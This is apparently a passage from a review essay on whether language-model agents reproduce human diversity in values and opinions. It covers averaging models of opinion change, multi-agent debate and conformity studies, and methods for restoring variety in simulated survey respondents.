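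*Value Drifts* has the advantage of following the same models from stage to stage. Lu and colleagues' test, which gave the same texts to both versions of Gemma, is similarly clean, but it concerns the model's internal representation of characters, not the answers of a population. The same is true of the shrinking distances between personas that Bhattacharyya and colleagues found in base and post-trained models. The studies that compare models' answers with human ones changed more than the training. Most of Murthy and colleagues' pairs also differed in fine-tuning data, and SimBench also changed the method of answering. These studies measured concepts, opinions and choices, with values at most a small part. In CVABench, all the agents whose values converged through reasoning ran on GPT-4o-mini, a post-trained model, so that experiment can't separate the effect of post-training from that of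 the pretraining text.

A fair comparison has to work for base models, which don't reliably follow an instruction to answer as a 60-year-old farmer. They can continue documents, so a researcher could give every version of a model the start of a completed questionnaire, with the farmer's details and a few of his answers filled in, and read the probabilities of the next answer the same way. OLMo-2 would be suitable because its base and preference-trained versions are both openly available. With the 40-item Schwartz questionnaire and answers from real people, the test would show how much of the spread in each value is missing before post-training and how much each later stage removes.

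## What happens when the agents influence one another

Respondents in a synthetic poll answer alone, but agents in a social simulation read one another's messages, which can make them more alike. The messages influence an agent by becoming part of its prompt. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026), for example, each agent starts with an opinion between −1 and 1. Before every post, the software repeats this opinion in the agent's prompt and adds up to ten randomly chosen posts by its neighbours in the network. The model then writes a short private justification, followed by a public post. A view that appears in many prompts is therefore likely to appear in more posts.

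### A small averaging model

In a 1974 model by the statistician Morris DeGroot, people repeatedly replace their opinion with a weighted average of their own and other people's. Suppose ten agents rate a claim from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), with two agents at each whole number, and in each round every agent moves 30% of the way to the group's average. The average stays at 0, and after five rounds an agent that started at 2 is at 0.34. A more diverse start would not prevent this convergence, because every agent's distance from the average would still shrink by 30% each round.

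In Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen's 1990 version of DeGroot's model, people hold on to their first opinion. If the agents give it 20% of the weight in every round and apply DeGroot's rule to the rest, the spread of opinions settles at 45% of its original size instead of vanishing. Repeating an agent's first opinion in each prompt may have a similar effect.

Language models depart from both versions because training has given them leanings of their own. To include this, let $b$ be the model's leaning, $\bar x$ the group's average, and $a$ and $c$ the weights an agent gives to the group and to the leaning:

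$$x_i(t+1)=(1-a-c)\,x_i(t)+a\,\bar x(t)+c\,b.$$

The table gives the state of the ten agents after five rounds if the model leans towards disagreement, with $b=-1.5$.

| Agents are pulled by | Average opinion | Standard deviation (start = 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| the group ($a=0.3$, $c=0$) | 0 | 17% |
| the model's leaning ($a=0$, $c=0.1$) | −0.61 | 59% |
| both ($a=0.3$, $c=0.1$) | −0.61 | 8% |

The agents' average answer moves just as far when they ignore one another, so a drift towards the model's default answer is not evidence of social influence. The answers can also become somewhat less varied without any influence. To measure the effect of conversation, researchers need a control group of agents that answer repeatedly without reading any messages.

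A leaning can also move agents outside the range of their starting opinions, which is impossible in DeGroot's model and in Friedkin and Johnsen's. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that in some language-model families, agents' support for the correct answer leaves this range. In other families, the starting opinion acts as the anchor, and the agents stay within the range.

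### Tweets, debates and group pressure

Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, did include such a control. Ten GPT-3.5 Turbo agents had different personas and started with the same spread of opinions as in the example above. At each of 100 steps, one randomly chosen agent wrote a tweet about a claim, and another read it and reported its own belief, which a second model converted to a number. Each of the 15 claims had a known answer and appeared in a true and a false version, such as that global warming is real or that it is a government conspiracy.

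On the false claims, the average opinion fell from 0 to −1.33 and the standard deviation from 1.41 to 0.60. (Chuang and colleagues report a starting value of 1.49, but the slightly different formula they use for their final figures gives 1.41.) On the true claims, the average rose to 0.52 and the standard deviation fell to 0.66. GPT-4 behaved similarly on the five scientific topics. When all ten agents began by strongly believing in the global warming conspiracy, they ended at an average of −1.3. Averaging their opinions could not have produced that, because none of them disagreed at the start.

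Agents in the control condition, which reported their opinions ten times without reading any tweets, also tended to move towards the truth, so much of the drift came from the model. Chuang and colleagues plot the control results for global warming, but the plot doesn't settle how much of the loss of variety the tweets caused. They also had no human data, and on some of their topics, such as whether fire is cold, people would agree too. The loss of variety matters more on a subject like global warming, where some real people reject the evidence.

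Telling the agents to dismiss anything that contradicted their beliefs kept the standard deviation between 1.24 and 1.65. This resembles older mathematical models, in which such confirmation bias splits a population into camps. But the result follows almost directly from the instruction, and without human data nobody can say how strong a bias would be realistic.

*Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024) describes debates between Republican and Democratic agents on issues that divide Americans, namely gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A model wrote life stories for 40 agents from each party. Before the debate and after each round, every agent rated the seriousness of the problem from 0 to 10, and these ratings did not appear in the conversation. Some debates included a third agent, instructed only "You are an American",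 to show the model's own leaning.

On GPT-3.5, this default agent hardly moved, and the partisans drifted towards it. It leaned towards the Democrats on every topic except immigration, so the Republicans' views shifted the most. The partisans drifted the same way without the default agent. Even two Republicans debating each other became more moderate. Groups of like-minded people can do the opposite. Taubenfeld and colleagues cite an experiment by Hobolt and colleagues in which groups of Labour or Conservative supporters in England became more polarised by talking among themselves.

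Taubenfeld and colleagues tested whether the model's leaning was responsible by changing it. They trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 2,000 answers it had written from a Republican point of view. In debates about racism, the default agent's final rating fell from 8.4 to between 0.4 and 5.1, depending on the training method. The partisans' ratings also shifted towards the new leaning, although their life stories were unchanged.

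This is good evidence that a persona does not fully override the model. The evidence that debating made the agents more alike is weaker, because the main experiments did not include agents writing about the subject alone. An agent might drift just as far during a long monologue. The results are also averages over 40 debates, so they show the parties moving closer together but not whether Republicans came to resemble one another more.

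Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) studied group pressure in *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration*. They assigned GPT-3.5 Turbo agents different nationalities, asked them a survey question about international relations, and excluded agents whose answers did not fit their country. Groups of five then discussed the question, and each agent answered privately before and after. The table shows how many agents changed their answer when instructed to debate.

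| Initial split of the five agents | Changed, smallest camp | Changed, largest camp |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | – | 15% |
| 4 to 1 | 46% | 31% |
| 3 to 2 | 44% | 31% |
| 3 to 1 to 1 | 55% | 42% |
| 2 to 2 to 1 | 63% | 50% |

The agents seemed to respond to any opinion they heard, whether or not most of the group held it. Of the lone dissenters who changed their answers, 88% adopted the group's final answer, which looks like conformity. But agents with one ally changed almost as often as lone dissenters, whereas in Solomon Asch's experiments on people, a single ally removed most of the pressure to conform. On reasoning problems, however, *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) finds that the size of the majority matters.

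The unanimous groups, where 15% of agents changed their answers, are the closest thing to a control because their members had no initial disagreement, but they still held a discussion. A better control would ask some agents twice with no discussion in between. A changed answer also does not always reduce diversity. In a group split 4 to 1, the four majority members together made about 1.3 changes on average, and the dissenter made about 0.5. If the majority members moved to different answers, the group could end up more divided than before.

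The agent due to speak first sometimes changed its opinion before the discussion began, just from learning who else would take part. Agents also sometimes claimed the wrong nationality. In cooperative discussions, about one message in 200 began with words like "As an X agent", where X was the wrong country. Baltaji and colleagues report that instructing agents to debate made this error rarer, although they state in their abstract that it made agents less constant overall.

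### Newer models and assigned values

These experiments used models from 2023 and measured opinions. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, tested more recent models on values. They built 1,238 personas from real participants in the World Values Survey and scored each as high, medium or low on two scales. The first scale runs from traditional to secular-rational values. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values. These broad cultural scales are different from Schwartz's ten values.

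Each persona had about six one-on-one conversations with other personas, on subjects such as water limits for farmers or the retirement age. After each conversation, the model summarised it and estimated its effect on the persona's values, and the software added the summary to later prompts. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged which values each persona expressed.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 4 E4B |
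|---|---|---|---|
| Expressed the assigned values in the first two conversations | 44% | 45% | 32% |
| Drifted afterwards | 1.9% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Balanced on both scales at the end (19.8% assigned) | 13.0% | 7.7% | 6.6% |
| Traditional and survival-oriented at the end (10.3% assigned) | 18.4% | 37.2% | 39.2% |

The first two rows use the stricter of two scoring schemes. The population drifted so little later that most of the change must have appeared within the first two conversations. Moderate people became rarer, as expected from value polarisation, but the population did not collapse to a single type. Several combinations that were rare at the start, such as secular values with a survival orientation, became more common.

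Atif and colleagues conclude that the main failure is in adopting the assigned values, not in keeping them. However, their first measurement includes up to two conversations, and Taubenfeld and colleagues found the largest shifts in the first round of a debate. A persona that adopted its values but was quickly influenced by another agent would therefore be counted as having failed to adopt them. Personas with a persuasive style had three to five times the odds of missing their assigned values, which suggests that the way they were told to talk mattered. Asking every persona about its values before the first message would distinguish a failure to adopt them from rapid influence.

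The values have no human comparison either. A real farmer with balanced survey answers might also sound concerned with survival when arguing about water, because the survey measures general values while the judge assesses only what a persona expresses on one subject.

### Communities with different values

If a simulation loses diversity, the society it produces may also behave differently. In *On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built communities of agents with different combinations of Schwartz's values, then had the agents interact freely and write a constitution. They report that more diverse communities had more stable values and devised more creative principles. The gains diminished as diversity grew, and extreme diversity made the communities unstable.

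The greater stability is surprising because, in the averaging model, members of a more diverse group start further from the average and so change more in each round. If stability here means that agents kept their values, then averaging alone doesn't explain it, and disagreement may have led the agents to defend their positions.

*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one behind CVABench) varied how many members of a community hold a value. In its environment, CIVA, 25 GPT-4o agents work in three factories and can share resources, attack one another or merge factories. Each agent needs about one unit of resources a day to survive. Even at perfect efficiency, the factories can initially produce only 25 units a day in total, barely enough to keep the starting population alive.

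The team used prompts to strengthen or remove one value at a time in 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the agents. When every agent lacked Benevolence, the population quickly collapsed. Strengthening Power in every agent kept the population low, while removing Tradition produced a brief boom. The effect of removing Benevolence changed sharply at about 25% of the agents, and the effect of strengthening Power did so at about 75%.

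The team measured how easily a community collapses by estimating the gap between its stable population and the threshold below which it tends to die out. The gap was 19.0 agents without intervention, 5.4 when Benevolence was removed and 11.2 when Power was removed, so both more and less Power could harm the community.

If a simulation's agents all have the same Benevolence, as CVABench's nearly did after eight rounds of reasoning, the simulation could therefore end up on the wrong side of such a threshold. But CIVA does not isolate the effect of diversity. Raising the share of benevolent agents from 0 to 50% increases both the average Benevolence and the differences between agents, while going from 50 to 100% raises the average further but removes the differences. A direct test would compare a community in which everyone is moderately benevolent with one that has the same average but in which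 half the agents are very benevolent and half are not benevolent at all.

The thresholds are also approximate, because the team tested only five shares. A community this close to starvation may depend on cooperation much more than most human societies do. CIVA's agents had no personas, and neither its results nor those of Huang and colleagues show how people with these values would behave.

### When a simulated society needs diversity

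In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that many social phenomena depend on differences between people, so researchers should limit their claims when a simulation lacks those differences. If all agents follow the same simple rule, the outcome is often predictable without a simulation. In voter models, for instance, agents copy one another's opinions until they agree, and mathematicians can derive how fast this happens. Differences between agents can set off chain reactions that are not predictable from the average agent's behaviour.

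Mark Granovetter's 1978 threshold model, which Wu and colleagues cite, shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose each of 100 people joins a riot once a certain number of others have joined, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts, the person with threshold 1 follows, and eventually all 100 riot. If everyone instead had the average threshold of 49.5, nobody would start.

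If the threshold of 1 becomes 2 and the others stay the same, the first person riots alone, because nobody is willing to be second. The average threshold rises by just 0.01 and the variance falls by about 0.1%. The example supports Wu and colleagues' argument, but it also shows that reporting the variance alongside the average, as they recommend, may not be enough. A simulation could match both numbers almost exactly and still predict a riot of 100 people instead of one.

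For other questions, the average is sufficient. In DeGroot's model with equal weights, the group's final opinion is the average of its starting opinions, however widely they varied. A shop can calculate its total sales from the average purchase and the number of customers. In the Keynesian beauty contest, players try to guess two thirds of the average guess. GPT-4 reproduced the most popular human guesses but produced other guesses too rarely. If the average of its guesses were still right, they would give the right winning number, although the number of players close to it could be wrong.

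Some complex patterns can also arise without diversity among agents. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, residents who all have the same mild preference about their neighbours can produce sharply divided neighbourhoods. Wu and colleagues accept this case and say that simulations may need less diversity for studying averages, or whether an equilibrium exists, than for studying tipping points or the path a society takes.

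Their claim that uniform agents make a simulation redundant is less convincing for language models. Mathematicians can predict a voter model because they know its rule, but nobody has an equally simple rule for GPT-3.5. Chuang and colleagues had to run their simulation to discover that a group of conspiracy believers would change its mind. The result told them more about the model than about people, but nobody could have predicted it.

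Wu and colleagues also reviewed 21 prominent simulation studies from 2023 to 2025. Fourteen compared their results with some human reference. All 14 checked the average, but only nine checked the variance, and seven of those nine found too little variance. Wu and colleagues judged that nine of the 21 studies addressed questions that need a great deal of diversity. Only four of these studies checked both the average and the variance.

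## Attempts to restore human variety

A remedy can raise the spread of a simulated population to the human level but give the variety to the wrong individuals, or produce combinations of answers that people rarely give. A full test checks the total spread, the match between each agent and its own person, and the correlations between answers to different questions. Few studies check all three. Of the 52 empirical papers that Ahn and colleagues reviewed, 35 checked only the average answer to each question, and another 11 also checked the distribution of answers.

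### A verifier trained on human behaviour

After finding that reasoning about values made agents more alike, Zhang and colleagues built the Context-Value-Action (CVA) agent, in which one model generates possible actions and another program selects among them. The first model is Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model, which they fine-tuned on the records of people in CVABench who were not held out for testing. They then had it generate ten versions of each action and used preference training to make it favour the version worded most like the real action over the one worded least like it.

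The program that chooses, called the verifier, receives a situation, a proposed action and a value profile. It uses the situation to decide how much weight each of the ten values gets, so Hedonism can count for more after an exhausting day than on a quiet morning. To train it, Zhang and colleagues had the writer produce five actions for each situation and compared their wording with what the person had really written or done. If $s_w$ is the verifier's score for the most similar action and $s_l$ its score for a less similar one, training minimises

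$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_w-s_l)}},$$

which pushes the first score above the second. When the finished agent has to act, it writes several candidates and keeps the one with the highest score.

| Agent | Base model | Deviation from human spread | Yelp rating correct | Yelp sentiment correct | Reddit attitude correct | Next place correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | GPT-4o-mini | +10.29% | 35% | 36% | 40% | 5% |
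| Four rounds of reasoning | GPT-4o-mini | −40.74% | 42% | 38% | 31% | 2% |
| Fine-tuning | Qwen2.5-7B | +18.68% | 43% | 33% | 52% | 23% |
| Fine-tuning and preference training | Qwen2.5-7B | +27.98% | 43% | 33% | 52% | 23% |
| CVA | Qwen2.5-7B | +1.06% | 47% | 36% | 53% | 32% |

CVA has the best spread and the best accuracy on everything except Yelp sentiment. The prompted agents ran on a different model, however, so only the last three rows give a reasonable idea of what the verifier adds. It improved place prediction by nine percentage points and rating prediction by four, but on Reddit nearly all of the gain over role-play was already there after fine-tuning. Even this comparison may not isolate the verifier, because Zhang and colleagues write in one place that only CVA's writer learned from value profiles, and in another that every agent received the same prompt, including the value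 profile.

CVA's spread of +1.06% is an average over the ten values, and the paper gives no separate figure for each value. The average could hide large errors on individual values, as the role-play agents' average did.

Another difficulty is that GPV, the tool that infers values from text, both supplied the profiles used to build the agent and measured how well the agent's population matched people. A model trained on human text alongside GPV's labels can learn whatever wording affects GPV's scores, whether or not that wording expresses a value. CVA's reviews and comments were also much closer to human length than the prompted agents' were, and length affects the noise in GPV scores. Some of the improvement in spread may therefore come from measurement error closer to that in the human scores.

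The accuracy figures are better evidence that the variety matches the right individuals, but they lack a simple baseline. Online ratings tend to cluster at the top of the scale, so a program that always guessed the most common rating might do quite well. For correlations between values, Zhang and colleagues analyse only the verifier's internal representation. They compare the order in which it arranges eight values around a circle (leaving out Power and Security) with Schwartz's order. Training raised the agreement from 0.48 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect, but the score uses whichever rotation fits best, so a random order would usually exceed 0.5. The result also doesn't show whether the agents' own values correlate as people's do.

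### Why this selection might preserve variety

CVA keeps the best-scoring candidate, as the reasoning agents did, but whether this narrows behaviour depends on how candidates are scored. The reasoning agents may have chosen whichever draft expressed a value most strongly. CVA's verifier learned to give higher scores to drafts that resemble the real behaviour of a person with the agent's profile in the same situation, which for a mildly adventurous reviewer should be a mild review. If the verifier recognised each person's behaviour perfectly and the drafts covered the whole human range, generating more drafts would bring each agent closer to the person it simulates and the population's spread closer to the human one.

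No real verifier is perfect. When the profile and situation give no information about how someone will act, the most typical draft is the most likely to resemble the real action. Suppose again that the drafts follow the same bell-shaped distribution for everyone. A verifier with no information about individuals would keep the draft closest to the centre, and with five drafts the standard deviation would fall to about 29% of its original value. A real verifier should lie somewhere between this case and the perfect one.

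The CVABench results seem to show some narrowing. Fine-tuning and preference training produced about 128% of the human spread, and adding the verifier lowered this to 101%. The close match may depend partly on how much excess spread there was to remove. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of rounds of selection and found that accuracy stopped improving after four, but they do not report the spread at each setting. If the spread kept falling with more rounds, the final figure of 1.06% above the human level would partly reflect where they stopped.

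### Training on survey answers

If the aim is to reproduce the percentages in a poll, developers can train a model on the percentages themselves. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, collected 3,229 questions from Pew Research Center's American panel, with the answers of groups such as people living in the South. The model sees a group and a question and assigns a probability to each option. Training minimises the divergence

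$$\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the group that chose option $i$ and $q_i$ is the model's probability. This is lowest when the two sets of percentages agree, so the model has no reason to turn a majority into unanimity. Training only on each group's most popular answer, which other researchers have tried, would give it one.

They tested the trained models on questions from other Pew surveys and on 133 questions from another organisation's survey, the General Social Survey. The table shows Wasserstein distances between the answers of the largest model, Llama-3-70B, and the human answers, averaged over 22 groups.

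| Source of the percentages | Pew questions | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Every option equally common | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Best prompt without training | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Trained on survey answers | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Another sample of people | 0.031 | 0.033 |

The last row is effectively the best possible score. Measured against it, training removed 41% of the avoidable distance on Pew's questions and 50% on the General Social Survey. The General Social Survey result is more encouraging because the training included no questions from that survey. Before training, the small Llama-2-7B barely beat a guess of equal percentages for every answer on either set, even with its best prompt.

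The method requires a large collection of real polls, and it produces a forecast for each group, such as Southerners, but not for the individuals in it. A researcher can draw simulated respondents from the forecast, but drawing the answer to each question separately loses any links between a person's answers that group membership doesn't explain, as happened with the decision models described earlier. Wasserstein distance also combines errors in the average with errors in the spread, so readers can't tell from the table how much of the improvement comes from restored variety.

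Ahn and colleagues found that training on individuals' answers damaged the links between answers rather than repairing them. In the Megastudy, it widened the spread of answers to nearly the human level but made the model worse at telling people apart. The same happened, more severely, with GPT-4.1-mini on Twin-2K-500, where the question-specific differences the model recovered fell from 5.67 to 0.52 percentage points of the variance.

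Their results for Socrates, the Qwen model trained on social science experiments, suggest that such training can look successful because the model learns about the particular studies it trains on, though little of this helps it predict people's answers in new ones. After supervised fine-tuning, Socrates predicted 7.57% of the variance in people's deviations from the average answer in the 170 studies it had trained on, but only 0.73% in the 40 it had not. GPT-4o-mini, without this training, predicted 1.50% and 1.77% respectively.

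### Personas built from a person's own answers

A researcher can also leave the model unchanged and give it more information about each person. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026) used respondents in France, Germany and Spain from a European survey of people over 50. Each agent in one set received seven demographic facts about a respondent. Each agent in the other set received about 175 of the same respondent's answers, on topics such as health, work and money, and had to predict the answer to a question left out of the prompt. The survey's privacy rules ruled out cloud services, so both sets ran on a compressed version of Qwen3-14B on local machines.

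As a baseline, they trained a random forest, a standard statistical method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, on other people's answers to each question. The table gives three of their 15 questions. The correlations measure how well each method predicts who answers high and who answers low, and the distances are total variation distances from the human answers.

| Question | Correlation: demographics | Correlation: 175 answers | Correlation: random forest | Distance: demographics | Distance: 175 answers | Distance: random forest |
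|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of living to a given age | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Chance of working full time after 63 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Satisfaction with life | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

Across all 15 questions, giving the agents a person's own answers reduced the average distance from 0.42 to 0.28. On the question about working after 63, people mostly gave very high or very low chances. The demographic agents put everyone nearer the middle, while the agents given 175 answers roughly reproduced the split.

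The random forest predicted individuals better on 11 of the 15 questions, but the richer agents came closer to the human distribution on eight. A forest that predicts a number roughly averages the answers of people with similar records, and by the law of total variance, such averages vary less than the answers themselves. The comparison on individuals was also somewhat unfair to the agents, because the forest learned from other people's answers to the same question. The agents don't need those answers, which a company asking a new question wouldn't have.

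The agents with 175 answers still avoided the extremes. Asked what €2,000 would become after two years at 10% interest, they gave the correct answer, €2,420, more often than people did, though less often than the demographic agents, which gave it almost every time. On a question about financial risk, they never refused to answer or said they didn't know. Their task may also have been easier than the design suggests, because the prompts could contain questions closely related to the one being asked. Garzón and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the random forest had the same advantage.

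The extra information seems to help more when it is more relevant. Ahn and colleagues compared personas in the Megastudy and found that GPT-4.1 predicted 0.10% of the variance in people's deviations with an empty persona, 2.19% with demographics and 4.44% with a full record of earlier answers. Ridge regression, a simple linear method, reached 9.00% from the same records, but it again had the advantage of other people's answers to each question. In Twin-2K-500, the model recovered 13.4 percentage points of question-specific differences on items about support for policies and only 0.4 on the other items, although people's stable differences were about equally large in both sets. The comparison doesn't show whether the records lack the information needed for the other items or the model fails to use it.

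Interviews may contain detail that a questionnaire misses. Anthis and colleagues report that the twins Park and colleagues built from interview transcripts had smaller differences in accuracy between demographic groups. That is an advantage when studying a minority, but the twins' high average accuracy doesn't show that their answers vary enough. The method also needs a willing participant and a long interview, so it extends what researchers can learn from a sample of people but does not replace the sample.

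Garzón and colleagues also tested relationships between answers. An earlier American study had found that attention to the future, tolerance of financial risk and financial knowledge each predict retirement saving, and that their effects depend on one another. Agents built from respondents to the 2004 General Social Survey answered the same scales. The demographic agents reproduced the separate effects but not the interactions. Agents with fuller records produced significant interactions, but with discrepancies in size and direction. Because an interaction in the wrong direction does not replicate the original finding, this is modest evidence that fuller personas restore the structure of human attitudes.

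### Adding stable differences

Researchers who lack a record for each person can generate individual differences artificially. *CrowdLLM* (Lin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) uses an unmodified language model to give a reference answer to each problem, and a much smaller model to vary that answer between participants. The smaller model is a variational autoencoder, which compresses data into a few hidden variables and can generate new examples by choosing random values for them. It uses a participant's profile and the problem to generate a "belief bias", which the program combines with the reference answer to produce the participant's decision. The same language model serves the whole crowd, which keeps the cost down.

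Lin and colleagues report promising accuracy and realistic distributions in crowdsourced labelling, voting and product ratings. The smaller model has to learn from human data how people deviate, so completely new kinds of problem remain difficult. They also note that variational autoencoders tend to produce smoothed output with fewer extreme cases, a drawback in a tool meant to restore variety. Because the program generates a separate bias for each problem, a participant's answers will be consistent with each other only as far as the profile, or a hidden variable kept across problems, connects them. That consistency matters little for estimating a crowd's average rating, but a study of political attitudes depends on it.

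Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave models the age, sex, race, education, party and ideology of respondents to three American surveys. The models' answers on unrelated issues correlated with each other 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly as real respondents' answers did, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance. The simulated Americans had the opinions of committed partisans, whereas most real people form their views issue by issue.

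Random answers hide this fault. If a fraction $r$ of the variance in each answer comes from stable differences between people and the rest is noise, then

$$\text{observed correlation}=r\times\text{correlation between the stable parts}.$$

Adding noise to personas' answers can make the correlations between their opinions match those of people. For example, if two opinions correlate at 0.2 among people and 0.4 among personas, adding noise until it makes up half of the personas' variance lowers their correlation to 0.2. Bang and colleagues found this pattern when they raised the temperature, asked for diverse views or added life stories. On Qwen3.8-27B, the personas' consistency when asked twice fell to between 33% and 59% of the human level. People switched sides on an issue in 8.1% of cases over ten days, while these personas did so in 15 to 18%. Surveying these personas twice would therefore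 show many opinion changes that were only noise.

Latent-Predisposition Personas (LPP) differ from one another in ways that stay fixed from question to question. Each persona gets a random level of interest in politics, random ratings of six of Schwartz's values, and random departures from its party's usual view on particular issues. For example, a Democratic persona might be somewhat more conservative on taxes than other Democrats. Personas that follow politics closely get no departures, while those that seldom follow it get many. The program then sharpens the model's probabilities, which is equivalent to sampling at a temperature of 0.15. A 60 to 40 split becomes about 94 to 6, so the persona nearly always repeats its answer. Finally, the program shifts the answers so that the percentages within each party match a real poll, while largely preserving the order of the personas along the scale.

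The next table compares how strongly answers to different questions correlate among personas and among people. A lower score means a closer match. Every score is for personas that are 90% as consistent as people, so that noise can't improve the result.

| Survey | Two samples of people | Qwen: LPP | Qwen: best other persona | Gemma: LPP | Gemma: best other persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political issues, 14 questions | 1.10 | 1.65 | 2.15 | 1.70 | 2.16 |
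| General Social Survey 2024, 12 questions | 0.72 | 1.11 | 1.36 | 0.95 | 1.39 |
| Federal spending, 5 questions | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

LPP did best in all six comparisons. It removed between 18% and 66% of the best alternative's excess error, so much of the fault remains. On GPT-6.1 Sol, the only closed model in the test, LPP had lower error when the program matched only the overall percentages (2.47 against 3.91) but higher error when it matched them within each party (2.22 against 1.91). GPT-6.1 Sol's interface gives no probabilities, so sharpening was impossible.

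LPP passes the test of total spread mainly because its percentages come from a human poll. It assigns predispositions at random and doesn't try to match them to individual respondents, as Bang and colleagues say. The predispositions also help only on issues mentioned in the persona.

The evidence that the value ratings help is weak. Removing them raised the error on Qwen from 1.68 to 1.78 but lowered it on Gemma from 1.84 to 1.74. One reason may be that the program draws each rating independently. As a result, one persona in nine considers both Tradition and Self-Direction very important, although these values conflict in Schwartz's model. Drawing whole value profiles from real respondents would be an improvement.

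Bang and colleagues also tested whether the language model was needed to turn these predispositions into answers. Instead of putting the predispositions in the prompt, they added them arithmetically to the model's ordinary answers. On Qwen, this gave an error of 1.74, close to LPP's 1.65 and far below the 2.51 of plain demographic personas. On Gemma, it hardly helped, with an error of 2.46 compared with LPP's 1.70.

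A simulated population can also have realistic correlations without a language model. A Gaussian copula draws correlated, normally distributed numbers for each simulated person, one per question, with the correlations taken from human data. It then converts each number into an answer so that the answers to every question match the human percentages. Bang and colleagues cite a finding by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė that such a copula matched the best language-model respondents. The copula needs human answers to the same questionnaire, so it can't predict answers to questions nobody has asked. But many published tests of simulated respondents use questions that people have already answered, and a language model should at least beat the copula on those tests.

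### Variety as a goal in itself

*Persona Generators* (2026) instead improves the program that writes the personas. A persona generator is a reusable function that takes a description of a setting and returns a population suited to it. An evolutionary search tries many versions of this function, keeps those that do well on six measures of diversity, and builds new versions from them. The resulting generators beat existing methods on those measures in settings the search had not used, and produced rare combinations of traits that ordinary prompting seldom yields.

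A simulated population can become too diverse in this way. If two traits occur together in one person in a thousand but in one persona in fifty, the population covers that combination but makes it twenty times too common. Such errors matter little for stress-testing AI systems, one of the intended uses, because a tester mainly wants to encounter an unusual customer at least once. For estimating public opinion, accurate frequencies matter more than coverage. The language model may also give similar answers for diverse personas.

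### Pilot studies and substitutes for people

Anthis and colleagues regard the lack of diversity as a tractable problem, along with bias, the tendency to please users, nonhuman mechanisms and poor performance in new situations. They think simulations are already good enough for pilot studies, in which researchers look for design flaws and estimate effect sizes, and for exploratory studies, in which a mistake does little harm. They see replacing human participants in a complete study as a later and harder goal.

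Agnew and colleagues argue that proposals to substitute language models for people "ignore and ultimately conflict with foundational values of work with human participants". A better simulation could answer the empirical part of this objection, which concerns failures such as the lack of diversity. But if people have a claim to be heard in research about them, even a simulation that perfectly matched the spread of human answers would not satisfy that claim.

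The strongest evidence for the optimists concerns average effects. In Hewitt and colleagues' test, GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in the experiments' results, while ordinary people who guessed the results predicted 84%. A researcher could reasonably use such forecasts to choose which of several messages to test on people. But Anthis and colleagues note that Hewitt and colleagues did not report how GPT-4 did on the results that people found hard to predict, which a researcher would most like to know in advance.

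Estimating the size of an effect is riskier, because a forecast can rank effects correctly while making all of them too large. Bang and colleagues simulated an experiment on how news stories change support for federal spending. The pattern of effects among Qwen's demographic personas correlated at 0.85 with the human one. But stories changed support for spending on the issue they covered by an average of 0.64 standard deviations among the personas, compared with 0.10 among people. The number of participants an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher who used this simulation to plan the real study would recruit about one fortieth of the people required. LPP reduced the effect to between 0.39 and 0.48, which would still make the sample at least 15 times too small.

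Suh and colleagues also want simulations to assist surveys, not replace respondents. They suggest using simulated answers to test an analysis before the data arrive, which only requires answers in the right format. They also suggest using simulations to identify groups that a survey should sample more heavily, which requires correct differences between groups. The untrained models that Chen and colleagues tested often picked the wrong group, so this use would need a model trained on survey answers and a check against people.

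The critics' case is strongest for studies that depend on particular individuals, on how opinions relate to one another, or on how opinions change. Ahn and colleagues argue that the accuracy a surrogate needs depends on its use. Estimating a population's average requires only correct averages, studying disagreement requires correct distributions, and making a claim about a specific person requires that person's own deviations. None of the surrogates they tested met the requirement for individuals, and most failed the one for distributions.

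Anthis and colleagues recommend using simulations for exploration, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false leads. A simulated population without minority views is poorly suited to this because it misses real possibilities, even though it produces few false leads. An objection held by 5% of customers could vanish, as rare answers did from Pew's synthetic polls. A researcher looking for unexpected reactions would do better with a deliberately varied set of personas, and could then ask real people how common each reaction is.
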